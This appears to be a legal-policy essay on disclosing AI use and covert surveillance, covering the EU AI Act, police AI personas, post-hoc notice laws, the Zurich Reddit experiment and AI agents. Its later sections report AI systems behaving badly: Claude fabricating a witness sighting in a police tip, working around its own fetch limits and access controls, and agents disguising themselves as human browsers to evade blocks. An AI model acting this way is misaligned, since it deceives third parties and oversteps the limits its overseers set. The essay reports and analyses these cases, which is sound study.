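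Under Article 26(10), police looking for a particular suspect or convicted person in recorded footage will have to get approval, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions courts can review. They won't need approval for a first attempt to identify a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. That exemption would probably cover many of Britain's 25,000 monthly searches, in which officers try to identify someone from a picture. Legislators postponed this part of the Act to December 2027.

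The EU's approach has an advantage over a test based on concealment, because police can't avoid needing a judge's approval by putting up a notice. But it is narrower, because it covers only remote identification by biometric data such as faces. A program that secretly followed someone by his red jacket would need approval only if another law required it.

### Software that reads emotions

Some systems classify people by their bodies without identifying them. Article 50(3) of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires deployers to tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition or *biometric categorisation*, such as software that guesses a person's age from their face. The duty applies even if the software analyses a recording later. Deployers can inform people with a sign, an icon or a spoken message. The European Commission suggests that a computer game that records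 players' faces to detect their emotions could show a message before it starts.

This is a duty to inform people, and deployers don't need anyone's approval to fulfil it. But the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, apart from medical and safety uses, so an employer can't make a banned use legal by announcing it.

The duty to inform people also depends on whether the system uses biometric data. If the letting agency gave its chatbot Claire a phone line and software that judged from callers' voices how desperate they were, the agency would have to tell the callers. If Claire drew the same conclusion from the wording of an email, Article 50(3) wouldn't apply, although the agency could exploit the applicant's desperation just as easily.

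Police don't have to tell people they are using emotion recognition if the law permits its use to detect, prevent or investigate crime, with suitable safeguards. General rules on police powers are enough to permit it, whereas a law must expressly authorise the use of an AI that talks to people without identifying itself. Emotion recognition therefore needs less explicit permission, even though people are less likely to notice it.

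### When the undercover officer is a program

The European Commission lists an "AI-undercover agent" among the systems that need not reveal they are AI. The law that authorises undercover work doesn't have to mention the specific AI system, provided the use falls within the authorised activity and the law clearly sets out its purposes, circumstances and safeguards. The exception doesn't cover systems that let the public report crimes, so a victim who calls a police hotline must still be told if an AI answers.

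In principle, a country could rely on a law written for human undercover officers. But those laws developed when undercover work was expensive. A force with ten undercover officers had to choose its targets carefully, which gave everyone else some protection. It has less reason to be selective if it can create another AI persona in a minute.

American police have already bought such personas. In April 2025, 404 Media and WIRED reported on Overwatch, a product from the New York company Massive Blue that creates AI personas to talk to suspects on social media and by text message. The personas described in the company's material included a fictional 14-year-old boy, for child trafficking investigations, and a "college protester". In Arizona, Pinal County agreed to pay $360,000 for a service with up to 50 personas, and Yuma County tried it for $10,000 but did not renew the contract.

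The reporters found no arrests resulting from Overwatch as of summer 2024. Their documents are good evidence of what the company offered and what the police agreed to buy, but much weaker evidence of how many people the personas talked to or how many of those people were suspected of anything. The protester persona is the most troubling example, because people who discuss a lawful demonstration with it may have done nothing to attract police attention.

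A British police force that wanted to do something similar would have to work out which rules apply. The 2000 Act has a separate approval process for a *covert human intelligence source*, which covers informants and undercover officers. It defines a source as "a person" who forms or maintains a relationship with someone for the hidden purpose of getting information. It also refers to the use of "an individual" as a source, and requires the police to put an officer in charge of the source's "security and welfare". A program is not an individual and has no welfare in the ordinary sense, so it almost certainly can't be a source itself.

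The officer behind the program might count as a source. The code says that someone who acts for a public authority and engages with people online without disclosing their identity may need approval as a source. If a detective tells a persona what to say and reads every reply, the detective seems to have formed the relationship, using the AI as a writing tool. That description fits less well if the detective starts 50 personas on Monday and reads a summary on Friday, because by then a suspect may have confided in one of them for days, and the detective might not recognise his name.

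If neither the program nor the officer counted as a source, the police would still probably need approval for directed surveillance, since they would be covertly monitoring someone's communications. But a superintendent can approve that, whereas using an undercover officer generally requires approval from an assistant chief constable. Replacing the officer with software could therefore lower the rank required for approval, even though the suspect would be at least as badly deceived.

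The police would also be freed from some useful duties. For every source, one officer must handle day-to-day dealings, another must oversee how the police use the source, and somebody must keep a record of that use. The duties also cover the source's welfare, which is the only part that makes no sense for a program. The rest might matter more for a program than for a person, because a program can hold hundreds of conversations at once and won't alert its handler to problems with an operation unless someone has designed it to.

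Crimes committed undercover are another difficulty, because the 2000 Act lets an officer authorise criminal conduct only in connection with a source who has also received the ordinary approval. If an AI persona with no connection to a source agreed to buy drugs, the police might have no way to authorise the deal. There appears to be no reported British ruling on any of this. Parliament could settle much of it by treating an AI persona as a source and naming the officer responsible for it.

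### Employers who watch in secret

Private employers don't need a superintendent's approval to monitor their staff. Even a police force doesn't need approval under the 2000 Act when it acts purely as an employer. If it secretly follows an officer suspected of breaking the rules by having a second job, data protection law covers this as a staffing matter. If it suspects the same officer of the crime of leaking secret information, it should consider getting approval, although the officer would be equally unaware in both cases.

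The European Court of Human Rights gives workers in Europe some protection, though it judges such monitoring afterwards. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had read the messages on an account that one of its engineers, Bogdan Bărbulescu, had set up to answer customers. It confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and fiancée, and then dismissed him. He knew the company banned personal use of its computers, but the Court held, by 11 votes to 6, that Romania had failed to protect his privacy. This was partly because its courts hadn't checked whether the company had told him in advance how far the monitoring went and that it might read the contents of his messages.

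The Court was more tolerant of secrecy in *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019). A supermarket manager had found that stock worth up to about €25,000 a month was going missing. He told the staff about new cameras at the doors but not about the hidden ones aimed at the tills. After ten days the footage showed cashiers and others helping to steal goods, and the company dismissed 14 people. By 14 votes to 3, the Court found no violation of their privacy. It relied on the reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct, the size of the losses, the short duration, and the tills' location in an area open to the public. It warned that the slightest suspicion of theft would not have been enough.

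Few of those reasons would support an AI that secretly reads all staff messages all year. Suppose the letting agency installed one to find out which of its 30 employees was leaking viewing times to friends. It might have grounds to suspect somebody, but the leaks would do only modest harm, and the program would read the private messages of at least 29 people who had done nothing wrong. A line in the staff handbook saying the agency "may monitor communications" would probably not be enough after *Bărbulescu*, because employees wouldn't learn from it that software was reading every message. The agency could still switch the program on without asking anyone, and a court would consider it only if an employee found out and could afford to sue.

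## When must people be told afterwards?

People can't object to secret surveillance while it is happening, so some laws require the authorities to tell them once it ends. Researchers who deceive the people they study have a similar duty to explain the deception afterwards. Both duties predate chatbots, and experience with them suggests how far a deployer could make up for hidden AI action by disclosing it later.

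### After a wiretap

The U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications* requires a judge who approves a wiretap to notify the people named in the order no later than 90 days after the order and any extensions expire. The notice gives the date of the order, how long it ran and whether investigators intercepted anything. It needn't include the reasons for the order or any recordings. The recipient can ask for parts of the recordings and the application, but the judge decides whether to release them.

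The 90-day deadline for notice runs from the end of the wiretap, so a longer wiretap can mean a longer wait. The average wiretap lasted 47 days, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, but one in a California drug investigation was extended ten times and lasted 330 days. Someone whose call was recorded on the first day could wait 420 days for notice, even without a postponement.

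A wiretap also picks up everyone who talks to the suspect. *United States v. Chun*, a court ruling on the notice rule, distinguishes people the judge must notify from people the judge may choose to notify. In 2025 a wiretap in a Californian murder investigation intercepted 298,626 messages in 90 days. The suspect's sister or dentist could have sent some of them and never be told they were intercepted. One argument for leaving this to the judge is that notifying everyone who had texted the suspect would also reveal that police had been investigating him.

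Defendants usually find out about a wiretap another way, because prosecutors can't use its contents in court unless they have given each party the order and the application, normally at least ten days beforehand. The judge's notice therefore matters most to people who are never charged, since they have no trial at which to learn about the wiretap. It also matters when a judge refuses to approve a wiretap that has already begun. In an emergency, investigators may start listening first and apply for approval within 48 hours. If the judge refuses, the person named in the application must still get a notice.

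A judge can postpone the notice if investigators show good cause in a hearing without the suspect. In a Philadelphia gambling case, a wiretap ended on 24 January 1970, and a court postponed the notice by 30 days. The notice followed on 12 May, 108 days after the wiretap. The court's postponement was modest and had a stated length, but the statute sets no maximum and doesn't require the judge to fix a new date.

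### Searches that people discover later

Police who search a home normally tell the occupier at the time. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress authorised federal "sneak and peek" searches, in which officers enter secretly and give notice later. The Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* sets out three conditions. The judge must find that immediate notice may have a bad result, such as the suspect fleeing or destroying evidence. The warrant must forbid officers to seize property, though the U.S. Code allows an exception where the court finds the seizure reasonably necessary. Officers must give notice within 30 days, or by a later fixed date if the facts justify it.

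Judges rarely refuse requests to delay notice of a search. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*, federal courts received 16,987 applications for delayed-notice warrants in the year to September 2023 and denied 73. They also received 9,328 applications to extend a delay, most often by 90 days, and denied four. Congress authorized these warrants in an anti-terrorism law, but 72% of them concerned drugs. *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches* (2014) argues that notice is part of what makes a search reasonable under the US Constitution, so a covert search is presumptively unlawful.

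Investigators may apply only when they have a good case, so the low number of refusals doesn't prove that judges approve whatever they are asked. But refusals rarely end the delays. If each request had the same 1 in 2,332 chance of refusal and each extension lasted 90 days, a delay would last about 575 years on average before a judge refused to extend it. Real delays end much sooner because investigators stop asking for extensions, so the people who did the searching largely decide when the occupier finds out.

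### How a postponement becomes permanent

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-511* (1978), which governs surveillance for foreign intelligence, expressly allowed a postponement of notice to become permanent. Officials could start surveillance in an emergency and seek a court's approval afterwards. If they didn't get it, the judge had to notify any American named in the application. The judge could postpone this notice for up to 90 days if the government showed good cause, and had to drop it altogether if the government showed good cause again after that. The people who were never notified had unusually strong grounds for complaint, because no court had approved the surveillance.

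An open-ended postponement can become permanent without anyone choosing permanent secrecy. The case becomes inactive, the investigator changes jobs, and nobody returns to court to have the notice sent. A delay with an expiry date is safer because someone has to act to extend it.

A bill on secrecy orders, which delay notice to people whose data the government has obtained, would follow this approach. Its text, published by Bill Sponsor, limits each extension to 90 days and requires the court to make a written finding every time, although for some offences the court could make the first order without one. A congressional committee sent the bill forward on 20 November 2025 (BillTrack50, 2025). Judges who must write findings might examine later extensions more closely than the first, or they might repeat the same wording each time.

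### Notice as the way into court

West Germany at first took the opposite position to the American wiretap law. Its surveillance statute provided that the person concerned was not to be notified, as *Klass and Others v. Germany* records. In December 1970 the Federal Constitutional Court changed this, requiring the authorities to tell people as soon as they could do so without endangering the purpose of the surveillance.

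A group of German lawyers complained to the European Court of Human Rights that some people under surveillance would still never be told. In its 1978 judgment, the Court reasoned that surveillance can be reviewed when officials order it, while they carry it out, or after it has ended. The person being watched can't take part in the first two reviews without ruining the operation, so somebody else has to protect her interests. She can take part in the third only if she knows about the surveillance. The Court therefore called notice "inextricably linked" to access to the courts.

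The Court still found no violation, because the threat that led to the surveillance might last for decades and a notice might reveal the intelligence services' methods or even identify their agents. The Court also relied on the two German bodies that supervised the surveillance, both independent of the officials conducting it. Notice was one safeguard among several, so a country could sometimes withhold it if the others were strong enough.

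*Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006) dealt with a gap in Germany's duty to notify people. Officials didn't have to notify people whose data they destroyed within three months, so they could have used the data, deleted it and stayed silent. The German constitutional court had closed this gap by limiting the exception to data that nobody had used before it was destroyed. It had also confirmed that an independent commission, not the intelligence service, had the power to decide whether a person should be told. The European Court found that these rules made the duty effective.

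In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights considered a system that gave the Russian police and secret services direct access to all mobile phone communications. The authorities never notified the people whose calls they intercepted. The Russian courts had rejected Zakharov's complaint because he hadn't proved that anyone had intercepted his calls. He could have asked for information about an interception, but only if he already knew the facts of it. The Court concluded that Russia's remedies were open only to people who had learned about the surveillance, for instance because prosecutors used it against them. It found a violation of the right to privacy.

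Judge Dmitry Dedov agreed with the result but disliked deciding the case without evidence that anyone had listened in on Zakharov. He said the tapping of the German chancellor's phone and other scandals confirmed that people find out about surveillance "sooner or later". But those scandals include only the cases that came out, and nobody can count the people who never found out. A chancellor also has far more people looking after her phone than most of us do.

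### A tribunal instead of a notice

Britain doesn't notify people after intercepting their communications, and the Court accepted this in 2010. Anyone who suspects interception can complain to a special court, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, without first proving that it took place, so the problem in Zakharov doesn't arise.

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights went further and said that such a remedy may sometimes protect people better than notice. The case concerned *bulk interception*, in which intelligence services collect huge numbers of messages and search them. Most of the targets live abroad, and the authorities may not know where to send a notice. National security exceptions could also cover so many cases that a duty to notify would have little effect in practice.

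The Court set conditions for a body that replaces notice. It must be independent of the government, hold fair proceedings and hear both sides as far as possible. It must give reasons for its decisions, which must be binding so that it can stop unlawful interception and have the material destroyed. The services must also keep detailed records at each stage to help an independent authority supervise them. The British system had other serious faults, including that a government minister, rather than an independent body, approved bulk interception.

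Courthouse News reports that a 2016 Polish law freed the authorities from having to inform people under surveillance. Five Polish lawyers and activists complained to the European Court of Human Rights about this, and also that people who suspected surveillance had no way to have its lawfulness reviewed. In *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland* (2024), the Court unanimously found three violations of the right to privacy.

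| System | Who is told | Ordinary deadline | How long it can be put off |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wiretaps | People named in the order, and others if the judge chooses | 90 days after the wiretap ends | No maximum |
| US delayed-notice searches | The person searched | 30 days after the search, or a later fixed date | Repeated extensions, usually of up to 90 days |
| US emergency intelligence surveillance that no court approved (1978 law) | Americans named in the application, and others if the judge chooses | None stated | 90 days, then permanently |
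| German surveillance | The person monitored | As soon as it is safe | For as long as notice would endanger the purpose |
| British interception | Nobody | None | Anyone who suspects it can complain to a tribunal |

A tribunal suits phone tapping because everyone has heard of phone tapping, and people with reason to worry can ask the tribunal about it. It would work much less well for the invented letting agency, whose applicants rarely suspect anything. If the agency scores 200 applicants wrongly and one in a hundred suspects that software was involved, the tribunal could hear from two of them, while a notice could reach all 200. However, a tribunal has the advantage of not relying on the agency to send anything.

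### Experiments that deceive people

Psychologists sometimes have to mislead people to study them. Someone who knows that an experiment is about obedience may behave less obediently. The Common Rule, the main set of US federal rules on research with human subjects, normally requires informed consent for research that federal agencies conduct or fund. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board, can waive consent only if the research involves no more than minimal risk, roughly the risks of daily life, and the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. It must also be impractical to do the study without the waiver and, if the researchers want to use identifiable information, to do it with anonymous data instead. Where appropriate, the researchers must give participants more information afterwards.

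Nobody can consent to a particular deception without spoiling it, but the same rules partly solve this problem. They exempt some brief and harmless experiments on adults from most of their requirements if the participants agree beforehand that the researchers may mislead them about the study. The participants then know that they may be deceived, but not how.

The American Psychological Association's ethics code adds a deadline. Psychologists who deceive participants must explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when the person's participation ends and at the latest when data collection ends. This explanation is part of what researchers call *debriefing*, and participants may then withdraw their data. If there are scientific or humane reasons to delay or withhold other information about the study, psychologists must take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of harm. The code allows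 deception only if the study's likely value justifies it and no honest method is feasible, and never about research they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.

People who post on a public forum haven't agreed to take part in a study, whereas laboratory participants usually have, even if they don't know exactly what it involves.

### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly tested AI on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI content. Willison (2025) writes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers used dozens of accounts, and PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports more than 1,700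 comments.

Language models wrote the comments, and the researchers checked that each one wasn't harmful by reading it before it appeared. In part of the experiment, a second model inferred a user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, and the first model used this profile to write an argument for that person. The forum's moderators said in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the ethics commission had originally authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting it.

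The accounts also made up personal histories. One claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and described what had happened to him at 15. Others posed as a trauma counsellor, a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient whom a foreign hospital had treated badly. These false claims were more deceptive than a plain argument from an unlabelled AI would have been, because people might give weight to what someone says from experience.

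The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, as part of the approved study. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules, but said that they couldn't have done the study if they had disclosed the AI, and that the subject was too important to leave unstudied. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its answer, and told the forum's users on 26 April. Someone who had argued with one of the accounts in November therefore learned about the AI around five months later.

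Even then, users got only a general notice, which the moderators posted to a forum with 3.8 million members. It named 13 accounts that were still active, and the moderators left those accounts' comments up so that people could read them in context. The list didn't include accounts that Reddit had already removed, so a user who had debated one of those might still not know. The American psychologists' code didn't bind the Swiss team, but under it the researchers would have owed participants an explanation by the end of data collection in March.

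The university's ethics commission investigated and gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It promised stricter scrutiny and coordination with communities before future experiments. It also said it had no power to prevent publication, and that the study's insights were important and its risks minimal. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen.

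Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025). The company said it hadn't known about the experiment until afterwards. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, it began issuing formal legal demands to the researchers. Reddit also suspended the accounts that the moderators had listed. The researchers later decided not to publish their results.

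The profiling is probably the study's weakest point under the Common Rule, because the researchers could have tested AI arguments without inferring anyone's ethnicity or politics. Their claim that disclosure would have ruined the experiment is stronger. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, without involving anyone who hadn't agreed. That method is less intrusive, but it can't show whether the person who wrote a post would have changed her mind. The researchers could still have asked the moderators for permission. The moderators say they would have refused, but that hardly justifies not asking.

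### Were the AI's arguments more persuasive?

The researchers' draft reportedly found the AI comments three to six times more persuasive than human ones. The forum measures success by "deltas", which users award to comments that have changed their view. But a user can award one for a small change, and nobody checked a month later whether the change had lasted. The experiments on AI labels measured people's attitudes before and after reading, which gives a better idea of how much those attitudes changed.

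The ratio also depends on whom the AI was compared with. Ordinary users reply when they feel like it, and some write only two lines. A fairer test would have asked people to answer the same posts with as much time and effort as the researchers put into their system. If, for example, 3% of ordinary comments win a delta, an AI that did six times as well would win one with 18% of its comments and fail with the other 82%.

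The invented life stories also make the result harder to interpret. If a user changed his mind about sexual assault after reading a supposed survivor's account, the apparent experience may have persuaded him rather than the argument. A human who lied as freely might have been just as persuasive. The moderators also objected that the researchers had used several models for different parts of the study. Since none of the AI comments were labelled, the experiment can't show how much smaller the effect would have been if they were. It does show that an AI could take part in a closely moderated forum for months without many of its readers knowing.

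### What a late notice can repair

Notifying people afterwards can give them a remedy if the notice includes enough information to act on. Colorado's account, given within 30 days of a refusal, is meant to provide such a remedy. The American wiretap notice at least includes dates, so the recipient knows what to ask about.

Requiring notice afterwards can also deter concealment. Suppose the letting agency gains £2 per applicant by hiding its software, one applicant in a hundred finds out unaided, and each of those costs it £100 in complaints. Hiding then costs £1 per applicant, less than the agency gains. If the agency must notify everyone and one in ten complains, the cost rises to £10 and hiding no longer pays. But if its managers can postpone the notice indefinitely for nine applicants in ten, the average cost falls to £1.90, and hiding pays again. Exceptions can therefore remove most of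 the deterrent effect of a duty to notify, even if the agency complies fully.

Correction is less certain. A Reddit user who learns that the survivor was invented can reread the exchange and reconsider. But he may not remember which of his opinions it affected, and he may have repeated the story to friends who will never see the moderators' post.

Telling people afterwards can't give them back the choice they would have had. The moderators described their forum as "a decidedly human space", and its users had chosen to argue with other people. By April, nobody could offer them that choice about a conversation from November. The right to withdraw data from a study comes closest, since participants can at least stop the researchers from benefiting further. If an agency still has a flat to let, it could do something similar by deleting the applicant's profile and having an employee look at her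 form again.

The notice can itself do harm. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. That doubt also affects users who weren't part of the experiment. But sparing people distress is a poor reason for silence, because it would best justify hiding the worst deceptions, which people would be most upset to discover.

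## What do AI agents owe people who never chose to use them?

The Reddit users in the Zurich experiment had at least posted an opinion and invited replies. Someone contacted by an AI agent may not have done even that. When the letting agency's AI agent emails a previous landlord for a reference, the landlord hasn't opened an app or accepted any terms, but he still has to decide what to do about the email.

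Most disclosure rules assume that the person affected is using a product or filling in a form. A chatbot's provider can put a label above the text box, and a company can state beside an application form that software will score it. But an agent reaches people through channels its provider doesn't control, such as a landlord's email, a restaurant's telephone or the page where volunteers review changes to free software. The notice therefore usually has to be in the message, the call or the note that comes with the code.

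Agents also make it easy to take up other people's time. Suppose a tenant's agent sends 200 enquiries about flats, and each takes five minutes to answer. With almost no effort, the tenant has taken up nearly 17 hours of strangers' time. If the recipients knew that an agent had written, they could send a short reply and wait to see whether the tenant was serious. But they might also leave every agent's enquiry until last, which would be hard on someone who uses an agent because she can't telephone or doesn't write the language well.

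### What the Commission expects of agents

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI, and paragraph 31 of the European Commission's July 2026 guidelines applies this duty to agents. It covers agents that can interact with the person instructing them, or with anyone else while they make bookings, handle correspondence, negotiate contracts or buy things. Providers must design these agents to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting.

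If a provider can't predict whom its agent will contact, the Commission wants the provider to build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instruct the agent to say that it is an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to reach a person. This includes people acting on behalf of an organisation. If an agent phones a restaurant, for example, it should tell the waiter who answers that it is an AI, even though the booking is with the business.

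A notice built into the architecture is also harder for a deployer to suppress with a prompt. The duty to give notice applies even when one agent works through another. If the letting agency's agent passes the reference request to a second agent that makes phone calls, the previous landlord should still be told that an AI is involved.

The person giving the instructions should get notices too. The Commission wants agents to identify themselves to that person at key steps, such as when asking for authorisation, including when they have relied on another AI's output. A tenant about to approve a lease might read "the landlord has agreed to the repairs" differently if she knew that an AI had also negotiated for the landlord.

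Unlike a company, someone who uses an agent for purely personal purposes doesn't have a deployer's duties under the Act, but the agent's provider still has its own duties. If a tenant has her agent haggle with Claire and it never says it's an AI, the provider may be in breach, but the tenant is not.

### Must an agent disclose whom it acts for?

The Commission says "must" for both disclosures, but its guidelines aren't binding. Article 50(1) requires the first disclosure but doesn't mention the person behind the system. Elsewhere in the guidelines, when the Commission sets out what a notice has to contain, it also mentions only that the other party is artificial.

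The best argument for the second disclosure is that it serves the rule's purpose, which, according to the Act's recitals, is to help people make informed decisions and judge how far to trust what they receive. The previous landlord can't do this if he learns only that an AI wrote to him. Before he reveals whether his tenant paid on time, he needs to know who is asking. That is more useful to him than knowing that an AI wrote the message, because the request could come from a letting agency, a debt collector or a former partner trying to find her.

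But recitals help to interpret a duty and can't easily create a new one. The same reasoning would also require an agent to disclose its instructions, which mattered much more than the AI label in the British experiment with a campaign's chatbot, but the Commission doesn't go that far. A provider threatened with a large fine could fairly argue that it couldn't have known from the article that it had to disclose whom its agent served. The duty to disclose that an agent is an AI would probably survive a challenge in the EU's Court of Justice, but the duty to disclose whom it serves is much less likely to.

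Other European laws fill part of the gap. Data protection law requires a company that collects personal data about the tenant from her old landlord to identify itself to her. Consumer law generally requires a trader offering something to a consumer to disclose its identity and that of any trader it is acting for. Neither rule would give the old landlord a general right to know who is asking.

The second disclosure is hardest to justify when an agent acts for a private person. Someone who phones a clinic to ask about prices doesn't have to give her name. She would lose that anonymity if she used an agent that had to give it. The agent could instead say that it was calling for a private customer, but the Commission doesn't explain whether that would be enough. A sensible rule might allow this for a question about prices and require a name when the agent asks for information about someone else.

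### Who else does an agent affect?

A provider can design these notices better if it knows who will receive them. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that a provider's most basic task is to list all of its agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. When they wrote in April, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and the AI Act doesn't define "agent".

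Most agents have a similar internal design, in which a language model calls outside tools, but their legal duties depend on the field they work in, the actions they take and whose rights those actions affect. Nannini and colleagues therefore favour an inventory, and they sort agents into nine categories by these factors. A recruitment agent, for example, ranks candidates, arranges interviews and drafts rejections, so it falls under the Act's rules for high-risk systems. A sales agent that drafts personalised messages to possible customers mostly has to meet transparency and data protection rules, although the recipients may never have heard of the company.

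A provider can list an agent's tools more easily than the people it will affect, because the provider chooses the tools but the agent decides how to use them. An agent with a tool listed as "sends email" could write to anyone with an email address. Suppose forty people apply to an agency for a flat, and its AI agent writes to two referees for each applicant and reads posts by five of each applicant's friends that mention the applicant. If none of these people overlap, the agent has affected 320 people, only 40 of whom chose to deal with the agency.

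An inventory that lists "referees" and "friends of applicants" would at least remind the provider to write a notice for each group. It wouldn't identify individuals, and it would miss any group the provider hadn't thought of. The agency could reduce this uncertainty by letting the agent write only to addresses applicants had supplied, or by having staff approve every new contact. Either restriction would slow the agent, and much of its appeal is that it can carry out intermediate steps without asking.

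Agents can also change after their provider has made the inventory. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Private renting isn't on the Act's high-risk list, so this probably wouldn't stop the letting agency from using its agent. But if the agent began telephoning applicants' employers in June, an inventory made in January wouldn't include those calls.

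### What agents disclose in practice

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., published February 2026) documented 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with developers. It found that most did not disclose by default to users or third parties that they were AI, and at least six made their visits to websites look like ordinary human browsing. The index predates both the Commission's guidelines and the start of the duty in Article 50(1), so some providers may have changed their agents since. It also relies largely on developers' documentation, and an agent could disclose more or less than that documentation suggests.

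An agent may imitate a human so that websites don't recognise and block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that the agent had posed as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that Perplexity had changed the software to get around Amazon's attempt to block it. Perplexity replied that the agent acts for the customer, with their permission, so it doesn't need to identify itself separately.

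In March 2026 a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction barring Comet's agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site, because a customer's permission was not the same as Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month. The injunction didn't finally decide the case, which concerned access to Amazon's computers. A ruling that Perplexity needs Amazon's permission wouldn't create a general duty for agents to tell people what they are.

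Amazon's position differs from that of a person whom a machine has misled about who is talking. Amazon earns money when customers browse, so it has commercial reasons to keep a rival's agent out. Like any shop, it also has reason to worry that customers may blame it if an agent orders the wrong thing. Perplexity's argument is strongest when a customer can't easily use the site herself, and weakest when the agent is disguised mainly to get past a block.

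The dispute shows a problem with relying on agents to identify themselves. If sites turn away agents that do so and let disguised ones in, providers have a reason to disguise their agents. Regulators could limit when a site may refuse an agent that identifies itself, but they would then be deciding how much control a company may have over its own shop. The Commission's guidelines deal only with the agent's side.

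### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026 an AI agent gave the Philadelphia police false information about a killing, and its developer, Anthropic, didn't notice for more than two months. Anthropic had assigned the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page came from PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips about open cases, and the model filled in the tip form.

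Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reproduces the tip. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", but the page didn't contain a description of the killer, so the model made up both the sighting and the resemblance. The model left the name and contact details blank. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. The ban on destructive submissions may have failed to prevent the tip because a false witness statement doesn't break a website.

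The police found out from Anthropic on 7 October, as CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The company had discovered the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). By those dates, Anthropic notified the police 81 days after the tip, and for the first 72 of those days nobody had noticed the tip in its logs. A strict deadline for reporting incidents could have shortened the delay by at most nine days.

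The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the department's officers found the submission in the website's records and confirmed that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded. The department added that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and that technology companies must take all necessary steps to stop their systems from giving police false information. Rosenberg's *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials also met Anthropic's representatives.

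No detective seems to have wasted time on the tip, but for Anthropic that was luck. If the spam filter had let the tip through, it could have sent investigators after the wrong person or raised the hopes of the victim's family. None of these people had chosen to use Claude. The police can't simply rely on a stricter filter, because a frightened witness might also write two vague sentences and leave out her name.

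Disclosure would have helped here. A detective could have discarded a tip labelled as coming from an AI, and the label would also have made the lie absurd, since a language model can't remember seeing someone in a street. But a model that identified itself could still have sent a pointless message, and labels wouldn't reduce the time needed to sort through thousands of those.

Article 50(1) might not have applied if the same thing had happened in Europe. The Act excludes testing before a system goes on the market, but the Commission notes that the exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. The provider could argue that filling in a form isn't an interaction, especially when nobody can reply because the contact details are blank. The police could answer that the form exists so that people will read the submissions, which makes contact with a person reasonably likely.

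### What Anthropic reported

The tip was one of several cases described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. In others, Claude ran commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, obtained data that should have required a token or payment, or got around limits on its own page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

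In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete its task, a pattern that Anthropic calls "persistence". The murder tip seems different because nothing blocked the model. It completed a task that nobody should have let it choose. A provider that trained its agents to stop at restrictions would therefore still need to teach them which actions to avoid when nothing blocks them.

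Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. That is plausible for the case in which a tip went to spam. Outsiders can't easily check the other cases, because the company withheld the organisations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic told each government agency involved and briefed the White House. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the White House then directed AI companies to secure their systems.

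The agencies therefore each got notice after the fact, but someone who uses one of their websites can't learn from the report whether that site was involved. If Claude only saw public records or sent a form that an official deleted, there may be nothing that person needs to know. The agency and Anthropic are best able to judge this, and both might prefer to avoid publicity.

Anthropic is also modifying Claude's training, and it has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Cutting off access protects strangers better than a label would, at least during tests. A company that sells agents to run errands can't do this for its customers' agents, because most errands involve the outside world.

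### What an identifier proves

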